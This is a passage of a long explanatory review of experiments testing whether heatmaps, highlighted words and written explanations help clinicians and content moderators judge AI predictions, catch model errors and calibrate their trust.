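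The surgeons' comments suggest why. The map marked locations but didn't indicate which feature mattered there or why. It highlighted part of a tumour's edge but not similar tissue, and sometimes highlighted areas outside the tumour. One surgeon wondered whether a coloured patch meant dead tissue at the tumour's centre, then noticed that other dead tissue had no colour. An odd-looking map also didn't reliably indicate that the AI was wrong. When surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how well the map matched their own judgement, they gave an average of 3.13 for one scan that the AI had graded correctly and 4.13 for one that it had graded wrongly.

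Before each heatmap appeared, the 35 clinicians were asked whether they would like to see an explanation, and 23 of them said yes for fewer than three scans in ten. They said yes more often when they disagreed with the AI.

The design may understate the map's effect, because the surgeons had already answered twice before they saw it, and people don't like to change their answers. Showing the prediction and map together might have produced a larger effect, in either direction. The study also included no radiologists, and the participants had only the scans to go on.

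### A biased model, with the evidence on display

For oversight, it matters more whether a heatmap helps clinicians recognise a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) by training some models to be biased. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them, chosen at random, saw explanations with the AI's predictions, and the other 231 did not. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Six of the nine descriptions came with AI predictions.

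In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the experiment, Malcom and Smith put clinicians' unaided accuracy at about 73%. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with a heatmap raised it by 4.4. Accuracy was therefore 1.5 points higher with the heatmap than with predictions alone, but a gap of this size between two groups of about 230 people could easily be chance.

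The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. One of them, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as signs of low bone density, and clinicians who saw them did not recover the lost accuracy. (Malcom and Smith describe the picture as a heatmap of where the model was looking, and don't name the saliency method.)

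This result counts against heatmaps more than the neurosurgeons' result, which could be blamed on a map that was hard to interpret. Here the map highlighted evidence that had nothing to do with pneumonia, which is the kind of flaw advocates hope heatmaps will expose. But a clinician would still have had to work out that thin bones suggest old age, that the model had used age as a shortcut, and that its prediction was therefore worthless. Jabbour similarly says in the university's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

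Still, six predictions give doctors little chance to learn a model's tendencies. A doctor who worked with this model for a month might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80, but the doctor would learn this from the pattern of predictions and could do so without a heatmap.

### How a better average can come with more errors

Both experiments point to a general problem with judging a display by average accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors who see its prediction answer correctly in 90% of the cases where it is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. Suppose also that adding a heatmap makes every prediction more convincing, which changes these rates to 95% and 35%.

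| Correct answers | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 76 | 7 | 83 |

Average accuracy rises by one point, but errors when the advice is wrong rise from 10 to 13, so overreliance increases by almost a third. A study that reported only the last column would make the heatmap look like a modest success.

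Whether the average goes up depends on how good the AI is. If $p$ is the share of cases where the AI is right, $g$ the gain in doctors' accuracy on those cases and $l$ the loss on the others, the overall change is

$$\Delta = p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

If the heatmap raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points when the model is right and lowers it by 15 when the model is wrong, the net change is zero at $p = 0.75$. If the hospital moves the system to a new site where the model is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the same doctors get 74 right with the prediction alone and 71 with the same heatmap display added. A trial with a good model can't rule out this harm unless it includes enough cases where the model was wrong and reports the results for them. In the neurosurgeon study, a participant who finished all 25 scans saw three such cases.

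### Displays that helped

In a 2022 online experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive either local explanations, which drew a box around the suspicious area, or global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's.

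| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical example of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, physicians were clearly more accurate with boxes than with examples, and they spent less time considering the advice. Weighted for six correct and two incorrect pieces of advice per physician, accuracy was about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. When the advice was wrong, physicians were slightly less accurate with boxes, but each saw only two such cases, so the difference could be noise.

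Physicians accepted the AI's advice more readily and after less thought when it drew a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. This is more worrying than their accuracy when the advice was wrong. It saves time and helps doctors who would otherwise reject good advice, but it would also make a bad system more dangerous. The physicians seemed unaware that the boxes influenced them more, since they didn't rate either kind of explanation as significantly more useful.

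When the system's advice was right, boxes helped the radiologists only if the system reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. This may be because radiologists could use a box to check a low-confidence suggestion for themselves, while the others needed the system to report high confidence before they would follow its advice.

Three radiologists prepared the explanations, including these boxes, to imitate a good AI system. Since the boxes were not saliency maps, the experiment shows how well-placed markers can affect physicians but didn't test Grad-CAM or attention weights. Every physician also saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes were more helpful than the prediction alone.

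Ud Din and colleagues describe several gains with computed maps. In one experiment, 16 clinicians were more accurate with finer-grained class activation maps in conventional colours than with coarser ones, so some of the disappointing results elsewhere may be due to poorly designed maps. Two before-and-after studies, with nine and four clinicians, also found that accuracy improved. The larger one used several methods, including Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), integrated gradients and SHAP. In a test during patient care at three centres, clinicians graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound more accurately with a real-time system that used Grad-CAM. Ud Din and colleagues don't separate the effect of the Grad-CAM pictures from that of the system's grades, so this test, like many other studies, may show the value of a prediction rather than of a map.

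A display seems most likely to help when it shows something the reader can verify immediately. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three kinds of explanation for a system that works out how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists said that one kind let them check individual lesions and catch the system's mistakes about them. It did not let them catch mistakes in how the system got from the lesions to a stage. Another kind followed clinical reasoning more closely and explained more, but took more effort to read.

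Written explanations can be checked too, and may do better than pictures. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* looked at how the format of a language model's explanation affects physicians reading radiology cases. A step-by-step argument for the diagnosis raised their accuracy by 7.2% over the model's standard answer without an explanation, and by 12.2% over no AI. The 7.2% is the effect of the explanation itself, and it is far larger than the 0.8 points from the neurosurgeons' heatmaps, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A list of several possible diagnoses did 9.7% worse than the step-by-step argument, so extra information does not explain the gain.

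### Displays that did not

Other experiments in the review by Ud Din and colleagues isolate the heatmap's effect better and are less encouraging. When 16 orthopaedists read images with the AI's predictions, adding Grad-CAM colours did not improve their accuracy. A study with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer added explanations in stages, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location and then to a more detailed map with confidence levels. As the explanations became more detailed, clinicians found them harder to understand and were less accurate than with the simplest version, though their trust stayed about the same.

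In a larger experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce their overreliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical descriptions. As with the boxes on chest X-rays, people had designed these explanations by hand, which is why Ud Din and colleagues left the study out of their main count. In one respect, this makes the study a better test of whether heatmaps can help, because if well-made heatmaps don't make radiologists more sceptical of wrong advice, a more faithful algorithm probably won't either.

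One possible reason comes from an eye-tracking study, in which physicians paid no more attention to the saliency explanations shown with an AI system's recommendations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A doctor has to look at a heatmap to catch an error with it, preferably for longer when something seems off. The explanations in this study were made by hand as well. The study also compared where physicians looked with how useful they said the explanations were, and Ud Din and colleagues cite it as evidence that clinicians' own reports overstate the benefit.

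Of 51 studies, Ud Din and colleagues count only four in real or nearly real patient care. In one, 45 physicians in an emergency department received an AI system's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians reportedly did not change their diagnoses. Because they received the prediction and the heatmaps together, this is at least as much a failure of the prediction as of the heatmaps, though it is often described as a failure of heatmaps alone. Another reading of the X-ray may not have added much in a busy department, where physicians had the patient in the room and other test results at hand.

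The case for replacing heatmaps with another kind of explanation is also unsettled. Radiologists reading prostate MRI rated saliency maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and the maps didn't improve their detection of lesions. Seven radiologists who used an interactive system that gave explanations in clinical concepts did better at scoring how suspicious a lesion was. But these results come from separate studies with ten or fewer radiologists each.

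Ud Din and colleagues also favour explanations by example, such as similar past cases or an altered image that would have received a different diagnosis. Their strongest evidence is an experiment with 118 people in which altered images scored higher than LIME and LRP on understanding and trust. The participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak support for advice about clinicians. Another study in the review found that prototypes and scores for clinical attributes made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this study under heatmaps, but it is evidence against explanations that use examples and concepts.

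### Good ratings and thin results

Attribution maps, which include every kind of saliency map in this literature, appear in 37 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. Clinicians generally like them. In a survey of 97 clinicians, Grad-CAM explanations of chest X-rays scored high on both understanding and trust, and 31 clinical geneticists were similarly pleased with saliency maps of patients' faces. For explanations of all kinds, the review classifies the results like this:

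| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Reported trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third row looks better than it should. Ud Din and colleagues illustrate its positive results with the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but that rise is the combined effect of the prediction and the map. They later say, correctly, that the map added nothing significant. Some other studies were probably counted the same way, in which case an unknown share of the row's 23 positive results is due to the predictions rather than the maps.

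The last row has very few studies, and the two positive ones tested designs meant to make doctors stop and think. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 readers similar cases instead of an overlay, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, whichever explanation they saw, including SHAP. This rate alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the compliance, because clinicians also follow predictions that come without explanations.

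Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and 33 of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer. The eight include the neurosurgeon study, the breast cancer study and the emergency department trial, none of which found that maps improved diagnosis. They also include the surveys of 97 clinicians and 31 geneticists, which measured only opinions. Ud Din and colleagues automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, which is sensible but means that the ratings partly reflect sample size.

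Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for results here. Another of the eight low-risk studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often understood less than they thought. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians and an AI system each gave reasons for their diagnoses. When the two agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between clinicians' trust and the overlap in reasons was only 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. Apparently agreement on the diagnosis was enough, and whether the reasons matched hardly affected trust.

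Explanations don't always raise reported trust. Of seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four found higher trust with explanations, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy but slightly lower trust. Clinicians who saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's result rated their trust at 4.62 on average, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Since the comparison is with a checklist, it can't separate the explanation's effect from the AI's.

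Almost none of this evidence concerns attention weights. Only two of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed used attention maps. One was on rectal cancer, and the other, which also used Grad-CAM, was on a system modelled on how radiologists read images. The review gives no separate result for the attention maps in either study, so a hospital that plans to show doctors attention weights has to extrapolate from experiments with gradient maps and hand-drawn boxes.

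### Why surgeons preferred to see uncertainty

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons from 12 countries what they would want to see during an operation. The AI system outlines the structures in view during endoscopic pituitary surgery, where a mistake could injure a major artery. The surgeons looked at five versions of the same still image, each with a different addition to the outlines, and rated how much they agreed with statements about each one.

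| Addition | "Satisfying" | "Useful" for their goals | Average of all five statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.32 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.13 | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.96 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| The two most similar training images | 3.70 | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.91 | 3.38 | 3.62 |

The saliency map had the lowest average, although the similar images scored lower on the statement about being satisfying. When the surgeons ranked the five additions together with the plain outlines, the similar images came last among the additions and the saliency map second to last. Neither ranked significantly higher than the plain outlines.

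Their reasons resemble those of the neurosurgeons who graded tumours. Some said the saliency map helped them understand how the system worked, but they didn't know how they would use the information. One said, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions." Others objected that the colours fell on the most obvious boundaries, while the danger lies in the less distinct areas next to them. A certainty map marks those areas, and several surgeons said it would show them where to take more care or use another instrument. The outlines may also have made the saliency map partly redundant, since they already showed where the system had found each structure.

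Khan and colleagues drew all five displays by hand, so the surgeons were rejecting the idea of a saliency map rather than a particular algorithm's errors. But nobody made a decision with any of these displays, and some surgeons also found the certainty maps cluttered or doubted they would be useful in live surgery. Surgeons also asked what a certainty of 75% should mean to someone about to drill next to the carotid artery. Khan and colleagues point to further simulation studies in which showing certainty may have helped surgeons match their trust to the system's reliability and operate better.

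## What content moderators do when shown highlighted words

A content moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Software usually removes the posts it rates most likely to break them, and people judge the rest, along with posts that users report and appeals against removals. X's 2024 transparency report attributes only 0.25% of more than two million removals for hate speech to automation alone, as cited in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Moderators work quickly. Professional moderators at Snapchat took 18 seconds per post on average, and the quickest averaged under 7, in a study reported in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024).

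Highlighted words could save moderators time, make their decisions more accurate, help them catch the model's mistakes or make the work less distressing. Experiments have found some of these benefits without the others. As with clinicians, average accuracy doesn't show whether moderators catch the model's mistakes.

### What a coloured word leaves out

Highlighting works well when the words themselves are the violation, such as a slur aimed at another user or an explicit threat. It works less well when the violation depends on how someone uses the words. One post in the data that Calabrese and colleagues used reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". A highlighter would probably colour "women" and "are scum", as it would if the writer meant the insult, and a moderator who read only the highlighted words would remove a post that rejects the insult.

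Models also mislabel harmless comments as toxic, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. One is a cheerful thank-you note with a swear word in it. In another, a Pakistani player complains about being banned for typing a slur for Pakistanis. Both comments contain an offensive word, so highlighting it could accurately show what the model relied on without helping a moderator decide whether to remove the comment.

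Irony and implied stereotypes cause the opposite problem, because there may be no word to highlight. "How brave of them to let a woman fly the plane" contains only harmless words. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) argue that moderators under pressure take a similar shortcut and assume that a post without hateful or profane words is fine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used SHAP to examine a harmful-content classifier with high overall accuracy, and found that it relied heavily on explicit words and had trouble with indirect toxicity. Highlights from such a model will look most sensible on explicitly toxic posts, which moderators can more easily judge without them.

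The Snapchat moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context most often left them unsure. Highlighting an unfamiliar word doesn't explain what it means.

### Catching a toxicity model's mistakes

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) tested whether highlights help people overrule a model. First, 54 crowd workers rated each of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Another 480 workers then saw 48 comments each and guessed what share of the raters had called each one toxic, choosing from four bands (0–25%, 25–50% and so on). They earned five cents for each correct guess.

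The study used comments that the model often got wrong. The model chose the right band for only 37.5% of them, compared with 86% of an ordinary sample. Using such comments was a good decision because highlights that merely made people agree with the model could not be mistaken for a success.

The highlights came from a kind of attention that selects words outright instead of giving them weights. One network reads the comment and picks words to colour, and a second predicts toxicity from those words alone. This makes the highlights more faithful than an ordinary attention display, although the first network still uses the whole comment to make its selection. Carton and colleagues also tried a partial version, which coloured only the most toxic passage, and a keyword version, which coloured words that a separate, simpler model associated with toxicity. Each row below covers 80 people. Carton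 and colleagues call guesses below the right band false negatives and guesses above it false positives.

| What participants saw | Right band | Guess too low | Guess too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
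| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Participants leaned towards the model's prediction whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the prediction raised their agreement with the model from 43% to 54%. With highlights added, agreement was 53%, so the highlights did not measurably help people catch the model's errors.

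When participants saw highlights without a prediction, they underestimated a comment's toxicity significantly more often and overestimated it significantly less often. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the coloured text and neglect the rest. They describe this as an effect of explanations in general, but when the prediction was also on screen, adding the full highlights changed each error rate by only about two points, which could be chance. Participants with highlights were also more willing to accept a "non-toxic" prediction and less willing to accept a "toxic" one. "Non-toxic" predictions usually came with little or no colour, which participants seem to have taken as a sign that the comment was harmless.

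Whether a platform should want this change depends on the posts it reviews. Underestimating toxicity does the most harm when many posts break the rules, and overestimating it does the most harm when most are harmless. The figures don't show how many violations people would miss, because a guess can be too low and still put the comment in a band that means most raters called it toxic.

The clearest benefit of the highlights was speed. Showing people the prediction slowed them down, and adding highlights brought them back to about the pace of people who saw only the comment. The keyword highlights did about as well as the faithful ones on every measure, which suggests that people used the colours to decide where to look and that how the colours were chosen didn't matter much to them. But about half the comments had little or no colour in any version, so the experiment could easily have missed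 a difference.

### Twenty-five professional moderators

Calabrese and colleagues had 25 working Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with structured explanations. A structured explanation colours parts of the post and labels them. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it marks "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

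Human annotators produced these explanations because the best available model scored only 53% on the task. The researchers made one explanation in five wrong to imitate a fairly good system. Half of the wrong ones presented a harmless post as harmful, and the others gave a bad reason for a correct flag.

Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. This comes to 18 minutes over 800 posts, which take about four hours. The rule text saved no time. Of the 25 moderators, 9 were significantly faster with structured explanations, 13 showed no clear change and 3 were slower. The three slower moderators all saw this format first, when they were still getting used to posts that many moderators found unlike their usual material.

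Neither format changed the moderators' accuracy significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. This is reassuring, because the moderators worked faster and bad highlights didn't measurably mislead them, but the highlights didn't help them make better decisions either. The accuracy measure compares the professionals' decisions with labels from crowd workers, so some of the professionals' "errors" may have been better judgements.

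Most moderators (84%) preferred the structured format to the alternatives, and 60% said they used it consistently. Only 8% said they used the rule text consistently, while 80% consulted it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it. Some complained about inaccurate explanations or said they still had to read the whole post to see how the writer was using the coloured words. The experiment had no version with colours but no labels, so the time saved may be due to the labels and can't be attributed to word highlighting alone, let alone to attention weights.

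### How far crowd workers stand in for moderators

Apart from the Snapchat experiment, these studies mostly recruited people from online job sites. Carton and colleagues call their task "quite abstracted from a true moderation setting", in which trained people apply a specific policy, usually after someone has reported the post. Lai and colleagues say that crowd workers don't represent moderators, who know their platform's material far better.

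The difference between crowd workers and professional moderators probably matters most for how easily explanations sway them. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful, but Calabrese and colleagues found no such effect in professionals. Explanations may also help experienced moderators less, because someone who knows the policy by heart has less to learn from a label. Crowd workers are more like new recruits, and like the volunteers who run many online forums and whose expertise varies. In research on distress, they are a poor substitute for professionals, who may read hateful posts all day for years rather than a dozen once.

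### Less discomfort, by one measure

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, asked 283 crowd workers, about half of them Asian, to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, six of them wrongly. One group saw no explanation, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier would no longer flag.

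Participants rated six negative feelings from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total rose by 3.42 points without an explanation and by 1.70 with highlights. The difference is modest, given that the largest possible rise is 24 points. It was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the researchers compared several measures across three groups, so it could still be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at the few most hateful words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, the work becomes more comfortable, but moderators who read this way can't recognise when abuse is being quoted. The same habit probably made Carton and colleagues' participants underestimate toxicity.

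The accuracy results are hard to use because the reported figures conflict. The paper reports a significant advantage for highlights over counterfactuals but none over no explanation. The printed averages are 47.6% and 46.5%, a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations, but the stated effect is 0.34, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Both averages are also below the 50% expected from random guessing. The researchers had chosen the flagged tweets on which the classifier was least confident, and these may have been too ambiguous for any display to help. Both groups given explanations also took longer than the group without them, so highlights did not save time as hoped.

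Park and colleagues hid or softened words instead of highlighting them. Eighty people played moderators at a fictional news site and judged comments in one of four forms: unchanged, with the targeted group's name covered, with offensive wording softened, or with both changes and the option to click for the original. In interviews, participants described the system as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the hateful content. But their questionnaire answers showed no difference in negative emotion or fatigue between the groups. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group, and two of the groups with altered text caught slightly more of the hate speech.

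The study had only about 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, if hiding the worst words has no measurable effect on distress, colouring them is unlikely to have a large one.

### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

Lai and colleagues instead tested whether highlights help people write rules for when to trust a toxicity model. They had once tried such a model on a Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to switch it off because it reported too many harmless comments. In the experiment, 240 crowd workers wrote rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the model calls it toxic, report it", and could search thousands of comments to see how a rule would work. Some saw only the model's predictions, some also saw the words it had used, and others saw both plus a list of the 15 words it used most often. A comparison group wrote keyword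 rules without any model.

Even the rules that crowd workers wrote produced reports that were correct more often than the model's, both on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data and on unfamiliar Reddit comments. But Lai and colleagues found no evidence that the highlights improved the rules. The list of frequent words helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit it made their rules' reports less accurate than those of people who saw only predictions.

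Lai and colleagues suspect that the list steered people towards common swear words, which are often harmless on Reddit. Their main example doesn't fit this explanation very well, since 58.6% of participants chose that word both with and without the list. Other words on the list could still be responsible.

The highlights didn't help participants work out where the model was reliable, even though they could look at as many cases as they liked. This casts some doubt on the hope that heatmaps work better for someone who can look at many cases. However, participants spent only about ten minutes on the task, and a moderator who used the tool for months might learn more.

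### When a model writes out its reasons

Large language models can explain in a sentence why content was flagged, even when there is no word to highlight. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which models handle easy cases automatically and give human experts reasons on the hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested written explanations with 454 crowd workers, who judged 30 posts, including 20 chosen for their difficulty. When experts wrote the explanations, accuracy rose by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on harmless posts that looked toxic. These results are much better than those of any highlighting experiment, but the study didn't test highlighting for comparison. The median time per post also rose, from about 11 seconds to 15.

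Explanations from GPT-3.5 were less useful. The paper's abstract reports a benefit of 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts, but its detailed results imply no benefit. Participants scored 56.4% with these explanations and must have scored about 56.9% with no explanation. Only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations for these posts were correct. When one called a toxic post harmless, 39.8% of participants judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Current models would surely write better explanations, but a wrong one could be just as persuasive. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated reasons written by newer models. Reasons for mistaken flags got lower marks for content but still read fluently, and some reasons exaggerated how toxic a post was.

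Written cues seem to help when they point out something the reader has overlooked. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) showed 232 people one group of annotators' verdict on whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, then asked them to judge for themselves. They also trained a language model to name signs in the conversation that the verdict had missed. People were accurate 60.9% of the time with these cues and 49.8% without them. Showing them a stronger model's prediction without an explanation did not help (48.2%). The cues point people to evidence without describing how any model reached its decision. Pointing to evidence also seems to be what highlights do best.

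The format of a model's written reasons can matter a great deal when the model is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied 450 ordinary users in Germany who reported illegal posts and had to choose which law each post broke. Their reports would go on to a platform's moderators. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason for it, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third group had no help.

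| Correct choice of law | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The difference in the top row could be due to chance, but the difference in the bottom row is very large. Most people resisted the wrong law even though the balanced format gave it the stronger arguments. The balanced format helped most when the wrong law was plausible, which is when people most need help. When the AI was right, people were somewhat faster with the single suggestion, taking a median of 204 seconds against 236. If the table's figures are accurate, the single suggestion would also give higher average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. A platform that measured only speed and average accuracy might therefore choose the format that is worse at catching errors.

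Neither format helps with posts that no person reviews. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a system for moderating hate speech from other cultures, three language models decide a case without human review whenever they agree. They agreed on 143 test posts and were wrong about 31 of them. They were more likely to be wrong about posts that native speakers also found difficult.

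## Whether the displays create trust the system deserves

Critics complain that attention displays and saliency maps make people trust a system too much, so that they accept its mistakes. Critics also complain that the displays barely change trust at all, which seems to contradict the first complaint. Both complaints have some experimental support, mostly from studies in which students or crowd workers named birds, judged reviews or solved mazes.

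Part of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "trust". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes users' trust as the main goal of research on explaining AI, but experiments on trust variously measure how much people say they trust a system, how often they accept its outputs, or how well they predict when it will be right. These measures can move in opposite directions. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), search results shown beside a language model's answers helped people notice false statements but also lowered their opinion of the model, so recording only opinions would have made the search results look like a failure.

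### Predicting when a model is right

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) is the best-known evidence for little or no effect. Akula and Zhu divided 180 students with no background in computer vision into nine groups. Every group saw photographs of birds and a model's predictions, and eight groups also saw one kind of explanation each. The students then said which images they expected the model to get right. The measure, "justified trust", combines the share of the model's correct predictions that people expected to be correct with the share of its errors that they expected to be errors. It is a sensible measure for oversight because someone who always trusts the model gets full marks on the first share and zero on the second.

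Akula and Zhu call five of the eight explanations attention-based: Grad-CAM, its forerunner CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad. None of these shows attention weights, and the model was a convolutional network without attention heads. Justified trust among students given these explanations did not differ significantly from that in the group without explanations. The paper gives no figures for this result, so readers can't tell whether the effect was negligible or the measurement was imprecise. The students rated the usefulness of these maps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for explanations that named concepts or contrasted the image with an alternative.

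*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment in more detail. The two papers are not independent, since Akula and Zhu worked on both. The participants were 150 non-experts and 60 experts who had trained image classifiers, with 12 non-experts or 5 experts in each group. They studied 25 images with the model's outputs, then predicted the model's answers for 8 new images shown without outputs or explanations.

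| Explanation during study | Justified trust, non-experts | Justified trust, experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| CAM | 24.0% | 37.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LRP | 31.1% | 51.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| The team's own method | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Akula and colleagues write that CAM, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did not differ significantly from no explanation. The SmoothGrad result in their table is hard to reconcile with this. The paper reports spreads of 2.7 and 2.9 points for the two non-expert groups and labels them standard deviations. Even if they are standard errors, the more cautious reading, SmoothGrad's lead of 16.2 points is about four times the standard error of that difference. LIME more than doubled the non-experts' score. The figures fit a small or uncertain benefit from CAM and Grad-CAM much better than the claim that saliency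 maps in general have no effect.

Non-experts who saw CAM, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps said they trusted the model less than people who saw no explanation did, although they predicted its answers at least as well. Whether the maps increased trust therefore depends on which result is used to measure it.

The two papers report different results on whether maps help people recognise the better of several models. In the 2022 paper, people with saliency maps did no better than people without explanations. In CX-ToM, people with Grad-CAM maps correctly picked the more reliable of two networks, though their average confidence was only 2.6 out of 9. That test had four people per group, so its result is weak evidence.

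*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) used real attention weights. Its model answered written questions about photographs, using weights over a 14-by-14 grid of image regions. Ninety people in six groups predicted, in more than 10,000 trials, whether the model would answer correctly. One group saw no explanations, one saw the attention map, and the others saw related displays such as boxes, highlighted objects or sentences based on the map.

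Explanations made these predictions more accurate, but the gain was statistically significant only when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, against p = 0.061 when it was right). This is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations caused overtrust. The test pools all the explanation groups, so it doesn't show how much the plain attention map contributed. The gain plausibly arose because viewers could see for themselves where the answer lay. If the question is what a man is holding and the map colours the sky, a viewer can guess that the model will fail. A doctor who doesn't yet know where the tumour is can't use a map in this way.

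In the same study, however, people who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions when the model was wrong. One group could redraw the attention map and watch the answer change. This made them more confident than the other groups, although their average accuracy was lower.

### Accepting advice, right or wrong

People in these experiments did not make decisions with the AI's advice in front of them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested that situation in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They first noted that earlier studies in which explanations improved decisions had used AI systems much more accurate than people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have looked like an improvement,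 even though leaving the task to the AI would have been more accurate still.

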